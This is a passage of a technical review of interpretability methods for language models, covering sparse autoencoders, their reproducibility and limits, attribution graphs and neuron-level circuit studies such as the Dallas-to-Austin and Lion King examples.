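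Rotation made a small difference. The correlation averaged 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after rotation, and the original units did better in all 12 comparisons. They also better matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences, with the correlation falling after rotation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The original units were also better matches for properties such as the grammaticality of a sentence or how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses. Simple classifiers could also rely on fewer of the original units than of the rotated ones. In Pythia models of several sizes, the advantage was close to zero before training and grew during training, so the models learn most of it.

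When de Varda and colleagues instead searched for the rotation that gave the best match, that rotation did far better than the original units in every model and comparison. They describe the units as partially canonical. They also cite earlier work in which the units of vision networks came much closer to the best rotation, which might explain why so many of the field's clearest examples of interpretable neurons come from InceptionV1, a vision network.

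They studied units of the residual stream, whereas Cammarata's claim concerns the neurons inside each layer. Those neurons may well come closer to having one meaning each, because functions such as ReLU encourage features to line up with them. De Varda and colleagues also stress that a unit can carry more information than a random direction without having a single meaning. In the residual stream, at least, most of the structure they looked for lies along directions that involve many units, and finding those directions takes a method that doesn't start from single neurons.

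## Do sparse autoencoders find the network's own features?

Since 2023, sparse autoencoders have been the standard tool for finding directions that involve many neurons. Many of the directions they learn make sense to people, but it is much harder to show that the network itself uses them.

### Learning a dictionary

Researchers pick one place in a trained model, such as a layer of neurons, run the model on a lot of text and record the activations there. Each record is a list of numbers, $x$. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each dictionary item $i$ is present:

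$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr)_i$$

where $W_e$ is a matrix of weights and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of item $i$, scaled to length 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

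The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. The dictionary usually has many more items than the layer has neurons, in line with the idea of superposition, so there are many ways to rebuild any given $x$. The penalty favours descriptions that use only a few items.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network uses one for words that start with S and the other for the word "short". On "short" the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The dictionary has one item along each neuron and a third that blends them, with direction (0.6, 0.8). Here are three ways to describe the activations, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b_d = 0$.

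| Description | "Starts with S" | "Short" | Blend | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate items | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Blend only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Blend, slightly weaker | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The encoder can produce the bottom row if the blend has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −0.05, and the totals for the other two items are negative. The blend's total is then 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.05 = 1.95. All three rows rebuild the activations almost perfectly, but only the top row matches what the network does, and it has the highest loss.

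The bottom row also shows that the penalty makes autoencoders underestimate how strong an item is. Many newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps the $k$ strongest items for each input and sets the others to zero.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had the first big success with the method in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They recorded 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, including items for DNA sequences and legal terminology. They argued that the typical item was interpretable, and that several had specific effects on the model and did not correspond to any neuron. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful algorithm might extract structure that the network's own layers cannot read. They took no position on whether a model is really composed of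 features or whether features are just a convenient description.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers held it at a high value, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a republished account of this work, notes that neuroscientists had earlier used dictionary learning the other way around, modeling biological neurons as the few factors that explain an image, while here the neurons are the data and the features are the factors. Some researchers hoped that a big enough dictionary would list every feature in a model, so that they could check, for instance, that the model would never lie.

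### Readable features from an untrained network

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any features that turn up in one must come from the text, the architecture or the tool. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks as a control. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

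- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights of the same average size and spread as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained tables that convert tokens into activations and back
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no word has a consistent representation.

They took 100 random items from each dictionary and had a language model describe each one and test the description, much as OpenAI did for GPT-2's neurons. The language model judged whether marks on some of a passage's tokens were in the right places, rather than guessing activations. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models. This fits an earlier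 result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers.

The items from the random networks show why this happens. One responded to the word "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "small". Even a random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, and an item that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature in training.

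Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they found a measure that does separate the two. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of an item's activation that falls on token $v$, its token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\ln\pi(v).$$

Entropy is 0 for an item that responds to one token and about 2.1 for an item that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

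Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline has fixed random directions, and another has a fixed random encoder. In a third, each direction can move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Most of the baselines' scores barely differed from those of ordinary trained autoencoders.

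| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders train in something like the lazy regime, where small adjustments to random starting weights produce most of the improvement. The third baseline is probably less damning than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, one of their models, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So "partly random" directions can still reflect a lot of learning. But the benchmarks can't show that a dictionary has found the right directions,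 since dictionaries with quite different directions do equally well on them.

### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched the items of two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted an item as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

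Two dictionaries of 32,768 items, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their items. Dictionaries of 131,072 items for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia items appeared in only one dictionary. Shared items were more interpretable on average, but many unshared items were interpretable too. One unshared item responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the item matched to it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

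Each run misses interpretable features that another run finds, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list. But it matters a lot which features don't recur across runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 items each on one layer of GPT-2. For each item in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, about 75% did. Around 52% of items reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and around 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the test ignores the encoder and the dictionaries are smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

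The unstable items also mattered much less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable items, and sets of unstable items four times as large because those are active less often. Deleting the stable items damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more. Unstable items mostly responded to rare surface patterns. For example, 39% of their descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable items.

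Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable items of different runs span much the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differ. To see how this could happen, they built artificial activations out of 100 known features, 80 with their own directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but items for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run arrives at its own set. They caution that this need not explain every unstable item in a real model.

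Reproducibility is also a better test than interpretability scores of whether features come from training. When the experiment was repeated on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that recurred fell sharply, although many features still got high scores for their descriptions. So the directions that recur in the trained model are mostly not artefacts of the architecture or the input text.

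Good reconstruction does not imply reproducibility, so researchers have to measure reproducibility directly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of its dictionary items strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of items were still unstable in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup.

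### Splitting, absorption and larger dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its items. In feature splitting, one item in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the example of an item for the word "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. But splitting can produce items that only detect particular words.

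Feature absorption is worse, and the numerical example above is a case of it. The blend takes over part of the "starts with S" direction, so the "starts with S" item does not respond to "short", although the network represents the first letter there. Anyone using that item to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without any warning. Researchers can catch this by training a simple classifier for the same property and looking for inputs where the classifier responds and the item does not.

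Both problems suggest that the items depend as much on the researcher's choice of dictionary size as on the model. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most developed reply. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and that these features occur in many combinations and strengths. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature will still recover the most common ones if it allows the right number of active items and any two features sometimes occur apart. Under these conditions, larger dictionaries should keep the items of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

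The requirement that features sometimes occur apart fails for "short", because the word always starts with S. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for features that always accompany another. For these features, a large enough dictionary should contain one item that is active whenever the general feature is and another for the specific feature, though their exact directions may vary. So a general item that disappears when a dictionary grows should return when the dictionary grows further.

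Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-item dictionaries had a counterpart in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15%. An item for words that start with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active items as the largest ones, which suggests that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active items.

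Some items that mixed unrelated meanings also split up in larger dictionaries. In a dictionary of 4,096 items, one responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate item for each.

This makes it less likely that splitting goes on forever, but the mathematical guarantee is quite weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees a number of features that grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. Leaving out constants, that is about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations. They tested embedding models, not models that generate text, and they varied the dictionary's size and data rather than its seed. Their results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries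 grow, because the number of reproducible items could keep rising while the number of unreproducible ones rises faster.

### What the dictionaries leave out

No dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several dictionary designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 items. In the table, "active items" is the average number of items an input uses, and "stable" and "unstable" mean the same as before.

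| Design | Active items | Share of variance reconstructed | Unstable items | Stable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each item) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Even the best of these left nearly 10% of the variance unexplained. Allowing more active items reduced this share, but in the TopK designs it also made the dictionary less reproducible. Nobody knows what the unexplained part consists of. It could be noise, many rare features, or structure that a sum of a few directions approximates poorly.

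The share of variance a dictionary reconstructs is also a poor guide to the share of features it has found. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most common, and TopK recovered 43%.

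When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they still reconstructed about 67% of the variance. The activations in these experiments were constructed as sums of sparse features, so a sparse autoencoder can miss a model's features even when they exist, and it can reconstruct activations well without finding many of them.

### Is a network just a sum of features?

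The hope of listing a model's features depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which people often assume without stating. According to this hypothesis, everything a model represents is a sum of linear features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand. There is a lot of evidence for a weaker version, that models represent many things as directions. That evidence does not establish the strong hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

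Models may combine concepts in ways that a list of features can't capture. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. Six dictionary items can describe all nine combinations, but a larger dictionary can hold one item for each combination, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is proportional to 2 with separate items and to about 1.41 with a combined item. In the extreme, a dictionary could hold one item for every training input and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. Peng and colleagues' theory partly addresses this problem, since a combined item fits exactly only while colour and shape keep the same relative strengths.

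A feature could also be a direction and still have no meaning in terms of the text. For example, a model might have a feature that counts how many times it has repeated a procedure, like a loop counter in a program. A researcher would learn very little from the passages that activate this feature, because what matters is its role in the computation. Researchers usually interpret dictionary items by reading such passages, so they could easily mislabel the counter or dismiss it as noise.

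Finally, a system can have knowledge without representing it anywhere in particular, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of continuations favoured it. One can find the decision inside the program, but there may be no variable that holds the reason. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, even a complete dictionary of its features might not contain the goal. All of this matters mostly to people who want to call a model safe because its dictionary contains no dangerous features. It doesn't prove that the strong hypothesis is false or undermine the features that researchers have already found.

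There is also direct evidence that some concepts are not single directions. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, much like the circles in networks that learn modular addition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) also found curved arrangements for colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved the model's activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", for example, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

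Two coordinates are enough to locate any point on a circle, but training a sparse autoencoder favors cutting the circle into pieces. On a circle representing the days of the week, for example, one dictionary item that points at Wednesday is sparser than two coordinates. If the concept varies continuously, the dictionary's size determines the number of pieces. With seven evenly spaced items on a circle of radius 1, describing a point with its nearest item gives a squared error of at most 0.19. The maximum is 0.05 with 14 items and about 0.01 with 28. A larger dictionary always reduces the error a little, and no particular number of pieces is the right one.

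Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders don't fit either option neatly. For calendar years, many dictionaries had some items for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. Different items covered overlapping stretches of the curve, so rebuilding it took many more items than it has dimensions. The researchers argue that this could explain why dictionaries trained from different random seeds differ, since there are many equally good ways to cover a curve. It could also explain why changing a single item often steers a model badly, because the change pushes the activations off the curve.

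Several 2026 methods look for whole regions instead. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the dictionary's directions into blocks, usually with the aim of one block per concept. For each input, two of their three designs keep the $k$ blocks with the largest overall strength

$$\|z_g\| = \sqrt{z_{g,1}^2 + \dots + z_{g,b}^2},$$

where $z_{g,1}, \dots, z_{g,b}$ are the coordinates within block $g$. The coordinates in a chosen block can vary freely, so there's no penalty for using two coordinates to describe a circle. Rotating a block's directions changes nothing, which removes one source of arbitrariness between runs.

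On artificial mixtures of known curves and surfaces, the blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of each one's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. This test favours the blocks, since Fel and colleagues built the data to match the method's assumptions. In real vision models, typical concepts had two to four dimensions, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the field's best example of single interpretable neurons, all read from one continuous curve. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, under the hypothesis that each feature has its own subspace, which may have several dimensions.

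These methods drop the assumption that a feature is one direction, but they still treat activations as sums of a few separate parts. They would not help with knowledge that is only tacit in a model, and it is not yet known whether their regions recur across seeds more reliably than ordinary items do on real language models.

### Causal tests

Sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct a model's activations, and their training doesn't account for how the rest of the model uses them. A learned feature's effects on the model's behaviour are therefore an independent check on it, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether deleting a feature removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else.

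Causal tests also need controls. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders edited facts as well as trained ones did, so a successful edit does not show that a dictionary has the right directions. Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared the effects of deleting two kinds of item from the same dictionary and found a large difference. But they deleted items in groups, so their result does not show what any single item does.

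The defenders' replies are strongest for directions that are common, recur across seeds and larger dictionaries, and worsen the model's predictions when removed. Random networks produce few such directions, so most of them probably come from training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, about half of the dictionary was this reproducible. The replies are much weaker for rare features, or as a defence of the claim that a dictionary is a complete list. Autoencoders recover rare features worst, and a dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs could easily depend on one.

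## Do the features explain how the network computes its answers?

An accurate list of every feature active when a language model answers a question would not be enough to tell how the model got its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a Texas feature is active, the model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. But the same features could be active if the model had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin and the Texas feature contributed nothing to the answer.

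A circuit can distinguish the two cases because it includes the connections between features. Labels are also easy to get wrong. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that seemed to represent totals ending in 5 but represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers could catch such mistakes because they could test an addition feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Nobody can test every relevant input for a feature related to, say, refusing requests.

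### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and see what happens to the output. Take a sentence that begins "The parents", which a model should continue with "are" and not "is". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The model's preference for the right verb is therefore

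$$m = \text{logit}(\textit{are}) - \text{logit}(\textit{is}).$$

There are several ways to intervene on a group of neurons:

- Zero ablation sets their activations to 0.
- Mean ablation sets each one to its average over many inputs.
- Patching copies in the activations that the same neurons have on another input, such as "The parent".

If patching from "The parent" makes the model switch to "is", the neurons probably carry information about whether the subject is plural.

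The choice of intervention can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that seemed to matter for multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answers didn't change. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The rest of the model therefore relied on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question. Zeroing neurons can thus show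 that a model depends on them without showing that they compute its answers.

For a whole circuit, one can measure both what happens when only the circuit is left and what happens when only the circuit is gone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores from earlier work:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

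$m(M)$ is the intact model's preference, $m(C)$ is the preference with everything outside the circuit set to its average, $m(M\setminus C)$ is the preference with the circuit itself set to its average, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference with everything set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the preference for "are" is 4 in the intact model, 3.6 with only the circuit intact, 0.4 with only the rest of the model intact, and 0 with everything set to its average, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

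Both scores are necessary because networks often have backups. If a model had two separate routes to "are", each sufficient on its own, either route would have a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness would also be 1, the worst possible score, because the other route would take over if the first were removed. Both scores measure only outputs, so they test what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. A high score doesn't show that anyone has described the intermediate steps correctly.

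### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a way to trace circuits without guessing in advance what they contain. They start from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder. An autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder learns to predict what a layer of neurons will output from what it receives. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's computation. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

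$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^{k}.$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features there, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of that layer's neurons. Replacing all the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original was more than 80% confident, and prompts the original got wrong.

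A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining anything, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real and the predicted outputs as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each of the others, at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original exactly on that prompt. It also makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product,

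$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them. The influences on a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. If a Texas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 3 to that total.

An attribution graph shows these influences for one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers prune the nodes that contribute least to the output. In one example, a graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the nodes that matter most, a graph of 55 nodes for 70%, and a graph of 27 nodes for 58%. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand, usually based on passages that activate them.

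In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. For the Dallas prompt, the graph had one path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and another from the word "capital" to features that make the model say a capital city. The two paths met at features that make it say "Austin". The model seems to reason in two steps, although the graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

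Since the graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model's answer was not a capital city. To find the California features, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. When they activated those features on the original prompt and suppressed the Texas features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a feature's label, because the result would be hard to explain if the Texas features were just a by-product of the computation.

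The method also showed Lindsey and colleagues that Haiku can plan its rhymes, though they had expected it to choose each rhyming word only at the end of the line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

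Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work, so its results do not depend on a single company's tools. But the researchers chose successful examples for these case studies. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those explanations capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

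### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is in explaining attention. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", a model that reads "Aunt" again will predict "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part, which researchers already understood in simpler models, where an attention head looks for words that followed "Aunt" before. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. On a question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph attributes this to a feature that responds to the text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model determined which date was right.

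Error nodes can hide the rest of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its cause. This failure is worrying because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

The graphs also contain only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers can find such features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they have to suspect suppression first.

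Cross-layer features can also misrepresent the order of the steps. Suppose feature A activates feature B, which then affects the output. Because A can write directly to later layers, the transcoder can have A produce B's effect directly and leave B inactive, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues found that, on an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features that each covered one layer. Most of this shortening is useful because it removes repetition. One single-layer graph, for example, had a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. But the cross-layer graph also hid features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other. So a graph alone can't show how much of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is real, although the interventions support the two-step route.

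The graphs are a good rough guide to the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The direction in which an intervention changed activations also matched well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew with each further layer.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

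Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and introduce errors, so it would help if circuits were just as simple without them. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject, some with a distracting noun, such as "cars" in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to pick neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

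They changed two things about earlier comparisons, which had found neurons inferior to autoencoder features. A layer of neurons computes its activations and then mixes them into a shorter list of numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had mostly treated this mixed list as the "neurons". One of the two changes was to use the activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that the individual units of the residual stream are only slightly better than a random rotation of them.

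The other change was in how they ranked the neurons. Ablating every neuron in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate its effect from a gradient,

$$\text{effect of } v \approx \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair. The estimate assumes that the model responds in a straight line, which it doesn't. Arora and colleagues first replace each nonlinear step by a linear one that gives the same result on the sentence in question, and then take the gradient. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is as good as circuits made of autoencoder features.

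Ameisen and colleagues had reported the opposite, that transcoder features clearly beat neurons. But they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, which discards weakly active but important neurons. Arora and colleagues object that a minimal comparison would trace influence through all the neurons in the same way as through the features. This criticism of the baseline seems right to me, though subject-verb agreement is a simple task that may favour small circuits.

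They also repeated the Dallas case with the version of Llama that answers questions. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they read automatic descriptions of them to choose 23 that looked especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, including neurons for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Strengthening or weakening the groups had the expected effect in five cases out of six. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

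A different model, analysed with different tools, gave nearly the same diagram, which is encouraging. But the diagram leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and the researchers who chose the other 23 already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem, because reaching 80% faithfulness on the agreement task took about 100,000 of them.

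### The Lion King neurons

The best-known recent demonstration comes from Goodfire's essay on clean neurons, and Yavuz gives its numbers. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire's researchers used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to the film. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

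This shows that the group matters to the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary, that no other group would work, or that the group has the same role in other questions. Yavuz tested these points on smaller models, with neurons he selected. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B did not fit on his hardware, and he does not claim to refute the result.

He wrote 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question a model could answer, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He measured the effect as a share of the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba", so an effect above 1 means the model now prefers "Simba". Twelve neurons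 have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so he could test every one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that flipped with the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers that flipped with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flipped the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
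| Median effect on the question they were chosen for | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The full group was rarely necessary, and on some questions a single neuron was enough. The effects carried over almost perfectly to rewordings of the same question but only weakly to different questions, so these neurons are not a general mechanism for the second step of reasoning. They also may not represent only Simba, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed most of the preference for the right answer too.

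The neurons' effects were roughly additive, so a group with twice the effect needed to overturn an answer can often be split into two halves that each overturn it. This could explain the subsets with no neuron in common without assuming that the model contains rival mechanisms. Such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model was less sure of its answer, with a preference below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the redundant voting that Shilov and colleagues found.

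The models are small, the questions are few, and the subsets are minimal only among the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected. Even so, "these 18 neurons" is probably best read as one group that is sufficient to change the answer, not as the mechanism that produces it.

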